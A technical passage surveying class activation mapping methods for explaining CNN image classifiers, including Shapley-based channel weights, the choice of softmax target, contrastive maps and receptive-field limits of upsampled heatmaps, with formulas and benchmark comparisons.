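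Adding each channel on its own has the opposite fault. The table compares the two measurements for the redundant pair and for a pair that works only together. In both cases $a=b=1$ and the score is 1.

| What is measured | $y=\max(a,b)$ | $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when one channel goes and the other stays | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Rise in score when one channel is added to nothing | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
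| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The Shapley value takes both situations into account, because it averages a channel's contribution over all the orders in which the channels could be switched on:

$$\phi_k=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(S^{\pi}_k\cup\{k\}\big)-F\big(S^{\pi}_k\big)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of channels, $F(S)$ is the class score when only the channels in $S$ are on, $\pi$ runs through the $K!$ orders, and $S^{\pi}_k$ contains the channels that come before $k$ in $\pi$. The redundant pair has two orders. In each, the channel that comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so $a$ and $b$ average one half each.

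In any order, each step starts from the score where the previous step ended, so the contributions add up to the full score minus the score with everything off. The Shapley values therefore add up to the same difference. They generally violate the sensitivity axiom, which would require both values to be zero for the redundant pair.

An exact calculation for 512 channels requires the score of every subset, about $10^{154}$ in all. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* first estimates the values by sampling random orders, each of which takes 512 runs of the later layers. On VGG-16 and Pascal VOC 2007, using these estimates as channel weights gave an Average Drop of 22.93% with one order, 17.53% with ten and 16.71% with a hundred. On ImageNet the improvement was slight, from 28.16% to 27.48%.

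### LIFT-CAM

The same paper proposes LIFT-CAM as a fast approximation. It uses DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value for the image with its value in a reference state, here with all feature maps set to zero. In the backward pass, DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the change in its output divided by the change in its input.

For the pair that works only in combination, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, the input of the ReLU goes from −1 at the reference to 1 at the image, and its output goes from 0 to 1. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 1/2, so each feature gets half a point, which is its Shapley value, whereas gradient times activation would give each a full point. The calculation needs a single backward pass.

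The approximation can still fail on redundant features. A network can compute $\max(a,b)$ as $b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. With $a=b=1$, the input of this ReLU is 0 in both the image and the reference, so the ratio is undefined. DeepLIFT then uses the gradient, which gives all the credit to either $a$ or $b$.

LIFT-CAM gives exact Shapley values when the layers above the feature maps are linear, as in ResNets. Even then, its heatmap differs from CAM's because it uses the Shapley value as the channel weight. That value already includes the strength of the channel's response, so multiplying it by the feature map counts the strength twice. A channel that responds twice as strongly contributes values four times as large to the heatmap. Dividing each Shapley value by the channel's total response, as Fu and colleagues do in their version of Ablation-CAM, would remove the double counting and restore the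 CAM heatmap.

### Second derivatives in ShapleyCAM

Cai, whose players are grid positions instead of channels, goes beyond the linear approximation in ShapleyCAM. The method uses a quadratic approximation, which also takes into account how the gradients change as other positions disappear. Let $x$ be the list of all responses in the layer, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over all orders then replaces $g$ with

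$$W=g-\tfrac{1}{2}Hx$$

The product $Hx$ estimates how much the gradient changes as the layer's activations go from zero to their actual values. Subtracting half of $Hx$ from the gradient gives an estimate of the gradient with every activation at half strength. For example, if $y=ab$ and $a=b=1$, both partial derivatives are 1, so gradient times activation gives contributions that sum to 2, although the score is 1. Both entries of $Hx$ are also 1, so the corrected weights are 1/2 each and the contributions sum to the score.

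The basic ShapleyCAM then averages $W$ over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with gradients, so its cells are no longer Shapley values. The variant ShapleyCAM-H keeps a separate weight for each position, as HiResCAM does. Neither has to build the matrix $H$, which would have about ten billion entries for the last layer of VGG-16, because software can compute the product $Hx$ directly with one more backward pass.

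On most convolutional networks, though, the correction is zero for the raw class score, because a ReLU network is linear in a small neighbourhood of almost any image and the score's second derivatives are zero there. The correction therefore does not help with a saturated ReLU or the redundant pair. On VGG-16 and the ResNets, all the curvature that ShapleyCAM measures comes from Cai's target score, which is the raw score plus the logarithm of the class's softmax probability.

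The measured gains are correspondingly small. Cai tested ShapleyCAM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a combined score out of 100 that rewards a low Average Drop, a small highlighted area, and a heatmap that stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 and Grad-CAM 78.64, while random channel weights scored 48.77. Average Drop was no better (13.85% against 13.84%), so the gain came from the other two parts, which don't measure faithfulness directly.

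### Combining gradients and masks

Several methods mix the two approaches. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines gradient-based and score-based channel weights. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues combine finished heatmaps in *Fusion-CAM* (2026). They expect gradient-based maps to be precise but noisy and incomplete, and maps made by masking to cover more of the object but with less precise edges.

Fusion-CAM starts with a Grad-CAM map and sets its lowest 10% of values to zero. It multiplies the photograph by this map and, separately, by a Score-CAM map, and records how far each masked photograph scores above a black image. These two numbers serve as weights for adding the maps. Finally, it merges the weighted sum with the Score-CAM map, after scaling each by its own masked score. Where the two have values $L_1$ and $L_2$, the similarity is $S=1-|L_1-L_2|$ and the result is

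$$S\max(L_1,L_2)+(1-S)\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}$$

This simplifies to the larger value minus half the squared difference. If one map has 0.8, the result is 0.78 when the other has 0.6 and 0.48 when the other has 0. The formula keeps much of what only one map highlights. Dekdegue and colleagues treat agreement between the maps as a sign of reliable evidence, but the weighted sum already contains the Score-CAM map, so some agreement is guaranteed.

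The results below are for ImageNet images and ResNet-50.

| Method | Average Drop, % (lower is better) | Insertion, % (higher is better) | Deletion, % (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 61.19 | 18.23 | 0.028 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 64.90 | 21.13 | 4.036 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 65.48 | 17.86 | 0.498 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 | 4.219 |

Fusion-CAM halves Grad-CAM's Average Drop but does slightly worse on deletion. Simply adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps already lowers Average Drop to 17.96%. Group-CAM, which merges similar feature maps before using them as masks, comes within a quarter of a point of Fusion-CAM on insertion minus deletion and takes about an eighth of the time.

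The Grad-CAM baseline also looks weak. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM must agree at the last feature maps before global average pooling, yet Dekdegue and colleagues report different Average Drops for them (26.32% and 22.53%), so the heatmaps probably came from an earlier layer. Cai used the maps just before pooling in a ResNet-50 and reports 13.84% for Grad-CAM. He used more images and a different target score, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between his Grad-CAM result and theirs is almost as large as Fusion-CAM's improvement.

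### What the measurements cost

The computation needed for Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM grows with the number of channels, and newer networks have more channels. The last feature maps of ResNet-50 have 2,048, four times as many as those of VGG-16. The run counts below are for 512 channels, and the timings compare each method with Grad-CAM on the same equipment.

| Method | Network runs for 512 channels | Time relative to Grad-CAM |
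|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 513 forward, most from the chosen layer up | 35 (Fu and colleagues, VGG-16) |
| Score-CAM | 513 forward | 144 (Dekdegue and colleagues, ResNet-50) |
| Integrated Score-CAM, 15 steps | 7,681 forward | not reported |
| Shapley values from 100 sampled orders | about 51,200 from the chosen layer up | not reported |
| LIFT-CAM | 1 forward, 1 reference run, 1 backward | not reported |
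| ShapleyCAM | 1 forward, 2 backward | 1.3 (Cai, ResNet-50) |

Four seconds hardly matter to someone explaining one X-ray, but they do when checking a whole dataset for spurious cues. Cai needed 30 minutes to process the ImageNet validation set with Grad-CAM, 40 minutes with ShapleyCAM and more than 32 hours with Score-CAM.

### Searching for the mask directly

Feature maps aren't strictly necessary for finding the part of an image that sustains the prediction. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that searches for that part directly. TRACE divides the image into 64 small regions and looks for the $k$ regions that give the highest class probability when the rest are hidden. Trying every combination isn't feasible, since there are about 150 billion ways to choose 10 regions out of 64.

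TRACE gives each region a number, initially zero, that controls how likely the region is to appear in a mask. In each round, it draws a batch of random masks with exactly $k$ regions, runs the network on each and keeps the best-scoring share. It then raises the number for each region that appears often in the kept masks and lowers the others, so later rounds concentrate on promising combinations. It outputs the best mask from any round.

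The search scores whole combinations of regions, so it handles a beak and a wing that count only together, but redundancy remains a problem. If either of two regions is enough for the prediction and $k$ is 1, both masks score equally well and the method returns whichever it finds. That mask marks sufficient evidence, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the network ignored the rest. Gu and colleagues also define a version of the objective that rewards masks whose removal lowers the probability, but their main experiments use only the version that shows the selected regions to the network.

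### Unfamiliar images and circular tests

All these measurements assume that the network's response to an altered input reveals something about its response to the original. Training photographs rarely contain large black areas, so the network may react to the blackness itself or to the edge of the mask. Air looks black in a chest X-ray, so covering a tumour with black may add evidence of air as well as remove the tumour. Score-CAM's gradual masks avoid hard edges but still darken most of the picture.

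Setting a channel to zero doesn't change the pixels, and zero is an ordinary value after a ReLU. But the resulting combination of activations may be one that the later layers never received in training, such as a cat's face with no response to fur. *DecomCAM* (2024) suggests that this kind of intervention explains Ablation-CAM's unusual results on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and that zeroing feature maps may not suit large pretrained models. Gradients avoid large alterations but therefore miss saturated features. Path methods such as Integrated Grad-CAM also run the network on darkened images, so they share the problem of unfamiliar activations to some extent.

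Another difficulty is that the usual tests of faithfulness also work by masking the image. Score-CAM finds its weights by masking the image with each feature map, much as Average Drop masks it with the finished heatmap, a resemblance Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Fusion-CAM masks the image with whole heatmaps to decide how to weight them, and Dekdegue and colleagues use Average Drop and a closely related measure to show that every step helps. TRACE goes furthest, since it maximizes the probability that an insertion test measures when the same regions are visible.

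Gu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the search optimizes what faithfulness tests measure. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know which part of an image is enough for the prediction. But it is a poor basis for ranking masking methods above gradient methods, because a network's reactions to black areas can raise a method's score without showing how the network processed the intact image. The advantage is also largest on the test that most resembles the method. Fusion-CAM halves Average Drop, but it raises insertion by only about a tenth and doesn't improve deletion.

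## Choosing which score the heatmap explains

All the CAM methods described so far explain a number that the network outputs for a class, usually the raw class score. In a classifier that ends in a softmax, the raw score is partly arbitrary, because many different sets of class scores give the same probabilities and each set can have its own heatmap.

### One classifier, two heatmaps

The softmax turns class scores into probabilities by

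$$p^c=\frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_d e^{y^d}}$$

Adding the same amount $t$ to every class's score multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^t$, so the probabilities stay the same. The amount can vary from image to image. For example, adding one vector to every class's weights shifts all of an image's scores equally, by an amount that depends on the image.

Suppose a network has two channels and two positions. It sums each channel's feature map over the positions and feeds the sums to a linear layer without a bias. The two channels respond with (4, 1) at the first position and (0, 2) at the second. The cat weights are (1, 0) and the dog weights are (0, 1), so the cat heatmap is (4, 0) and the dog heatmap is (1, 2). Adding (0, 5) to the weights of both classes changes the cat weights to (1, 5) and the dog weights to (0, 6).

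| | Cat map | Dog map | Cat minus dog | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (4, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, −2) | 0.73 |
| After adding (0, 5) to both classes | (9, 10) | (6, 12) | (3, −2) | 0.73 |

The two networks give the same probabilities for every image, yet the peak of the cat map moves from the first position to the second. Conservation doesn't help choose between the maps, because each sums to its own network's cat score (4 and 19). The difference map is the same in both networks. It shows that the first position favoured cat over dog by 3 and the second favoured dog over cat by 2.

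The argument doesn't depend on this architecture. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) adds an arbitrary function of the image to all class scores and concludes that single scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) makes the same argument for HiResCAM, where adding any one matrix to the maps of all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a network so that its raw-score heatmap tends to be the same whatever the class, while the heatmaps from its probabilities stay as they were before the alteration.

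### How much the shift matters in ordinary networks

These examples show what could happen to a heatmap. Ordinary training makes a large shift of this kind unlikely, at least in the last layer. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to a class score. It is $p^c-t^c$, where $t^c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the $p^c$ and the $t^c$ add up to 1, so these gradients add up to 0 over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the classes' weight vectors in a final linear layer, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls that average towards zero. (Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient separately, such as Adam, can let it drift.)

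This probably explains why the maps from *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) match Grad-CAM's on ordinary ImageNet networks. *DiffGradCAM* replaces the class score with its difference from the mean score of the other classes, which cancels any shift shared by all the scores. If the scores of all classes average zero, this only multiplies the class score by a constant slightly above 1. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced an early version of DeepLIFT, had already proposed a similar correction, subtracting the mean weight over all classes from each class's weight.

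Subtracting the mean score still leaves the evidence that a class shares with its closest competing classes. For example, if fur raises the cat and dog scores equally but lowers the scores of many vehicles and tools, it still counts as evidence for cat after the subtraction. For a user who wants to know why the network chose cat over dog, this is a bigger problem than the arbitrary shift, and it occurs in ordinary networks.

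### What each target explains

A CAM method can explain any number computed from the class scores, called its target. Write $E^c$ for the map that Grad-CAM makes from the raw score of class $c$, before the ReLU. Cai proves that using the softmax probability as the target gives

$$p^c\sum_{d\neq c}p^d\,(E^c-E^d)$$

This is a weighted sum of difference maps, in which more probable rivals have larger weights. The same relation holds for HiResCAM and any other method whose map is linear in the gradients. Dividing the sum by $p^c$ gives the map for the log-probability. Dividing again by $1-p^c$ gives the map for the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p^c}{1-p^c}$, in which the rivals' weights add up to 1.

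| Target | Question it answers | Affected by a shift? | Scale when the network is confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score $y^c$ | What raised this class's score, including evidence shared with other classes? | Yes | Unaffected |
| Probability $p^c$ | What would change the probability of this class? | No | Shrinks with $p^c(1-p^c)$ |
| Log-probability $\ln p^c$ | What would change the training loss if this class were the label? | No | Shrinks with $1-p^c$ |
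| Log-odds | Why this class rather than the others, weighted by their probabilities? | No | Does not shrink |
| Difference $y^c-y^d$ | Why this class rather than class $d$? | No | Does not shrink |

For a single image, the maps for the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by a positive factor. In the cat and dog example they are about (0.59, −0.39), (0.81, −0.54) and (3, −2), which look identical after rescaling for display. Consistent with this, Lerma and Lucas found that probabilities and log-probabilities gave barely distinguishable Grad-CAM maps in their example. They did see a visible difference with a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, because the factor changes along the path.

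The shrinking gradient is therefore mostly a numerical problem for Grad-CAM, but it does occur in practice. Cai shows a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The map from the raw score highlighted the animal, but the map from the probability did not. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't distinguish such a probability from 1, so the factor $1-p^c$ becomes zero and the axolotl's own map drops out of the sum. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores, although they generally favour probabilities.

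Log-odds avoid the dilemma. Software can compute them directly from the scores, as $y^c-\ln\sum_{d\neq c}e^{y^d}$, without computing $1-p^c$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same comparison for language models, to trace an output to training documents. There too, the gradient of the log-probability vanishes as the output's probability approaches 1, but the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the scores doesn't.

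The difference from a single rival answers what *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases as "Why P, rather than Q?". Such maps can also account for the probability exactly. Setpal and Liu subtract HiResCAM maps and show that, for a network with one linear layer after its last feature maps,

$$p^c=\frac{1}{\sum_d e^{-D^{c,d}}}$$

where $D^{c,d}$ is the sum of the difference map for classes $c$ and $d$, and $D^{c,c}=0$. In the example this gives $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$. But a network with 1,000 classes has 999 difference maps for each class, so a user has to pick a rival or average over several.

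### Does the target change the result?

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested the choice of score on a VGG-16 trained to recognize 200 bird species. They repeated an earlier experiment that used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the two leading classes, they kept the parts of the image with positive heatmap values, blurred the rest and measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map.

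| Class explained | Share, intact image | Share, raw-score Grad-CAM | Share, Grad-CAM from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The difference is largest for the second class. Keeping the regions its raw-score map highlighted usually didn't put it ahead of the first class, because much of that evidence supported both classes. The raw-score maps of the two classes looked alike, while the probability maps were almost complementary.

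This test measures the competition between the two classes, so it favours a target that includes it. In a separate experiment, Eriksson and colleagues changed the pixels slightly in the direction of each target's gradient. The raw score's gradient mainly increased the raw score, while the contrastive gradients increased the probability and the accuracy. So a raw-score map can be faithful to the raw score but a poor guide to the decision.

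Many papers don't state which score their heatmaps explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes this lack of clarity and finds that CAM methods tend to perform better when they explain probabilities. Two published Grad-CAM results may therefore differ only because they explain different scores.

### Finer-CAM

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, apply the contrast to classes that look alike. Their example is the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM highlights the blue body for both species. Finer-CAM replaces the class score with

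$$y^c-\gamma\,y^d$$

where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. For Grad-CAM, the new channel weight is simply $\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$. The method averages the maps for the three most similar classes and then applies the ReLU. In the grosbeak example, it highlights the wings. It needs no image of the rival species, because the classifier's own weights supply the comparison.

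The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. Suppose a cell has a value of −1 for the grosbeak and −3 for the grandala. The difference is 2 in favour of the grosbeak, but the ReLU would set both values to 0, so subtracting the finished heatmaps would give 0.

By default $\gamma$ is 0.6, so Finer-CAM removes only 60% of a shift common to all classes. In the cat and dog example, this setting gives (3.4, −1.2) with the original weights and (5.4, 2.8) after adding (0, 5). The second position changes from evidence against cat to evidence for it, although the probabilities do not change. Only $\gamma=1$ cancels the shift completely. Zhang and colleagues chose the default by measuring how much the network's confidence fell after they masked the highlighted pixels.

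Finer-CAM was tested with linear classifiers trained on top of CLIP's image encoder. The main measure, relative drop, is the fall in the target class's probability after masking the top-ranked pixels, minus the fall for the most similar class. With 5% of the pixels masked, relative drop rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM on a set of 525 bird species, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on car models. The ordinary deletion score improved from 0.079 to 0.076 on the birds and didn't change on the cars. On a second bird dataset, the share of the heatmap inside the object's bounding box rose from 58.2% to 62.9%.

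These gains are small, and the relative drop rewards the contrast that Finer-CAM computes. Comparing only with the second most likely class gave an even higher relative drop, 0.198, but did not improve deletion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison directly optimizes the relative drop. Comparing only with the fourth most likely class gave 0.174, the same as plain Grad-CAM, so the benefit depends on choosing a close rival.

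### ShapleyCAM's target

Cai wants the contrast that comes with probabilities but not their vanishing gradient. ShapleyCAM, whose channel weights include a correction from second derivatives, therefore explains the sum $y^c+\ln p^c$. With Grad-CAM's weights, this target gives the map

$$E^c+\sum_{d\neq c}p^d\,(E^c-E^d)$$

One of Cai's examples is a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. Grad-CAM's raw-score map for the cat also highlights the dog, and using the combined target removes this error. The combined target also produces a correct map for the axolotl, because the first term remains when the second vanishes.

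The first term also brings back the dependence on arbitrary shifts. In the cat and dog example, the map changes from (4.81, −0.54) to (9.81, 9.46) when the weights shift. The balance between the two terms also depends on the network's confidence. When the network is confident, the map is practically the raw-score map, but when it is less confident, the map includes a substantial contrast. Two heatmaps from the same network can therefore explain different quantities. The log-odds keep the contrast at full strength in both cases and don't depend on the shift.

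### A separate branch for the heatmap

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) trains a second classification head just for the heatmaps, to correct the additive shift and a related fault that the paper calls sign collapse. Subtracting 2 from all four weights in the cat and dog example leaves the probabilities unchanged but turns the cat map into (−6, −4), which the ReLU makes blank. The sign of a channel weight therefore doesn't show whether the channel supported the class.

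Their method freezes the original network, including its softmax head, and adds a second head of the same design with new weights. A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns each of the new head's scores into a separate probability, and training treats each class as a yes-or-no question. An ImageNet picture is a positive example for one class and a negative example for 999, so the loss counts the positive example 999 times as much. Unlike with softmax, adding a constant to all scores changes the outputs, so the size and sign of a weight have a definite meaning. The softmax head still chooses the class, but the heatmap comes from the new head, with negative channel weights set to zero.

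With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's Average Drop fell from 29.53% to 3.66% on car models and from 46.38% to 19.07% on bird species. The results with VGG-16 were mixed. Plain CAM's Average Drop rose from 31.45% to 43.58% on the cars, and LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ did worse on the birds. The new head increased training time by 5% to 21% and the time per image by 14% to 19%.

Some of the improvement may come from discarding the negative weights. For CAM on ResNet-50, 47.69% of ImageNet pictures had both the right class and a good enough box with the original head. The new head, which restores the weights' signs, lowered this to 39.82% when the negative weights stayed and raised it to 49.44% when they were removed. Removing negative weights can also spread the warm area, which tends to lower Average Drop. A fair comparison would remove them from the original head as well.

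A heatmap from the new head also doesn't, strictly speaking, explain the original classifier. The two heads share their feature maps, so the new one can show which information in them helps to recognize a cat, but the original decision never used the new weights. If two channels both detect cats, the softmax head may rely on one and the new head on the other. Oh and Noh also train the new head on the correct labels, not on the original classifier's predictions. When the original classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, the heatmap may therefore show evidence for a class that the new head correctly predicts is absent. People often want a heatmap to explain this kind of error.

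Checking how often the two heads agree would be a sensible first test, but the accuracy figures cover only the frozen head. Even if the heads agreed, they could be using different channels. A stronger test would remove the channels that the new head weights most and measure whether the original probability falls.

To explain an existing softmax classifier, a user can take the log-odds or the difference from a chosen rival class. Both cancel the shift without any training, and their signs have a clear meaning relative to the other classes. A separate sigmoid head instead scores whether the features indicate a cat at all, regardless of what else they indicate. If the classifier has a single sigmoid output, such as tumour or no tumour, its raw score is already the log-odds. Setpal and Liu point out that HiResCAM is already contrastive in that case.

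## From the feature grid to image pixels

A CAM method ends by enlarging a small grid to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap is accurate only if each cell depends solely on the pixels beneath it, which is almost never true in a deep network.

### What a cell can respond to

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can affect the cell's value. For a network without branches, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width as

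$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Pooling steps count as layers. A 3×3 filter widens the receptive field by two positions, and every earlier layer with a stride of 2 doubles the spacing of those positions in pixels.

For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The patch beneath each cell is 16 pixels wide, so a cell in the middle of the grid can respond to an area 150 times as large as its patch. ResNet-50 has branches, and the longest path in its original design gives a receptive field 483 pixels wide. That is more than twice the width of the image, so every cell can respond to the whole image.

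The pixels in a receptive field don't all have the same influence, though. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that central pixels have many more paths through the network to the cell than pixels near the edge. Three layers of 3×3 filters have a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels. Along one dimension, the numbers of paths from the seven pixels are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one.

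With more layers, the distribution of influence approaches a Gaussian. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows linearly, so the influential pixels fill a shrinking share of the field. Stretching the grid over the image therefore has some basis as a rough approximation. But the proof by Luo and colleagues assumes equal or random weights. They also found that the influential region grows during training, and a network can learn to rely on pixels far from the centre.

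### Changing the image until a cell goes silent

*FAME*, whose face-recognition networks had cells that drew on the wrong part of the face, tests the assumption by altering the image. To find the pixels that one cell depends on, the method adds up the absolute responses of all channels in that cell and looks for a changed image $\bar x$ that brings this sum towards zero. It starts from the original image $x$ and repeats the step

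$$\bar x\leftarrow \bar x-\eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\bar x}}{\max|\nabla_{\bar x}|}$$

The method updates the image $\bar x$ 500 times using $\nabla_{\bar x}$, the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels. With $\eta=1/255$, the most strongly changed pixel moves by one brightness level in each step. Blurring the total change, $|\bar x-x|$, produces a map.

In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. These examples show that the assumption can fail, but not how often or by how much. The altered pixels also needn't be the ones that caused the response. A cell that responds to an ear might stop responding because the ear fades or because a distracting texture appears next to it.

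The same procedure can explain a classification if it lowers the class score instead of a cell's response, and it then needs no grid or enlargement. On 5,000 ImageNet images, *FAME* compares the methods by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how much the network's performance degrades. With 10% of the pixels removed, the result was 0.43 for FAME and 0.27 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). With half removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 against 2.17. FAME's lead at 10% is hard to interpret because the method searches for the pixel changes that lower the class score most, and the test measures something similar. Its map also ignores the direction of each change, so it can mark background where the search added evidence against the class.

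The face recognition results help separate two sources of error. These networks flatten the feature maps into one long list, so the same response can have a different effect at each position. On pairs of frontal and profile faces, with the deepest network, the deletion score was 74.9 for Grad-CAM and 55.8 for FAME (lower is better). A variant of Grad-CAM that keeps a gradient for each position scored 59.3, so it achieved most of the improvement while still working on the feature grid. FAME took about six times as long as Grad-CAM.

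### Networks that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network whose output provably doesn't depend on the bottom of the image. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16 and permanently zeroed all weights between the bottom nine rows of the 14 by 14 grid and the first fully connected layer. The five remaining rows of cells lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, but their receptive fields extend down to row 170. The 54 rows below that, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output.

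After training on ImageNet, this network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 composite images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen strip. They also used an image generator to make 100 pictures of one animal on top of another, which looked more natural than the composites. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the unseen strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%.

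| Method | Unseen strip, composites (%) | Unseen strip, generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure real changes in the score, but they still highlight the unseen animal almost as much as Grad-CAM does. Like Grad-CAM, they give each channel a single weight, so a channel that detects fur highlights both animals.

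A theorem in the same paper concerns untrained networks with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. If half of the linear layer's weights are zero and there are more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive even in the unused half. This result is weaker than the experiment's. Random weights are equally likely to produce negative and positive sums, so the average is positive only because Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero.

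HiResCAM avoids the unseen strip, but enlargement alone still makes its heatmaps for this network wrong. The cell values are correct, including the zeros in every row below the fifth. After interpolation, the heatmap is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. The network can respond to rows 89 to 170 through the receptive fields of the upper cells, but the heatmap can't highlight any pixel there, whatever the photograph. If an animal's paws in those rows raise the score, the heatmap places that evidence higher in the image.

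### Fine detail from shallow layers

A heatmap made from an earlier layer has smaller cells with narrower receptive fields, but it is noisy and looks similar for different classes. At the end of its first stage, a ResNet has 56 by 56 cells, each covering 4 by 4 pixels. The channels there detect edges and textures that occur in many kinds of object. A channel that detects vertical edges responds to the legs of dogs, cats and chairs, and a single weight for the channel can't separate them. *CAMERAS*, which combines feature maps and gradients from several image sizes, gives this insensitivity to class as the reason CAM methods have to use coarse, deep layers.

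Guided Grad-CAM, from the original Grad-CAM paper, adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation carries the gradient of the class score back to the pixels and sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. The combined map can show single whiskers or stripes.

The enlarged Grad-CAM map hardly changes over a few pixels, so any detail finer than a cell has to come from guided backpropagation. Much of that detail is probably edges in the photograph, because the backward pass ends at the first layer, where many filters detect edges, and reproduces the patterns of the filters that responded. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a network's upper layers with random numbers and found that Guided Grad-CAM's maps barely changed. Those layers choose the class, so detail that remains after their weights are randomized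 can't be specific to it. A sharp whisker in such a map shows that there is an edge at that point and that the Grad-CAM map has high values nearby, but it is poor evidence that the network used the whisker.

LayerCAM is better suited to shallow layers because it weights each position by its own positive gradient. The vertical-edge channel can then contribute to the heatmap at the dog's leg without also contributing at the chair's. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), merging LayerCAM's maps from shallow and deep layers improves object localization and segmentation compared with using a single layer, though neither task measures faithfulness.

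*HiRA-CAM* (Nerurkar and Minai, 2026) extends LayerCAM by adaptively using activation maps from all layers of the network. Nerurkar and Minai report more focused heatmaps than LayerCAM's and better results than LayerCAM or Grad-CAM for object classification. A more focused map is easier to read, but it is more faithful only if the network relied on equally concentrated evidence.

### RefineCAM

RefineCAM, by Domeniconi and colleagues, combines layers by multiplication. It works with any CAM method. If $L_{l'}$ is that method's map at layer $l'$, enlarged to the size of the image, the refined map for a shallow layer $l$ is

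$$R_l=\prod_{l'\ge l}L_{l'}$$

The method multiplies the maps from the chosen layer and the deeper ones pixel by pixel, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The deeper maps suppress detail in the shallower ones that is unrelated to the class. With four layers, a pixel with a value of 0.9 in every map gets 0.66 before rescaling, while a pixel with 0.5 in every map gets 0.06.

Multiplying maps from different layers removes any pixel that is zero in one of them. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM can't recover important regions that the original maps omit. The enlargement error makes this worse. In the network that ignored the bottom of the image, HiResCAM's deep map was blank over rows 89 to 170. Multiplying by it would erase those rows from any shallower map, even one that had correctly marked the animal's paws.

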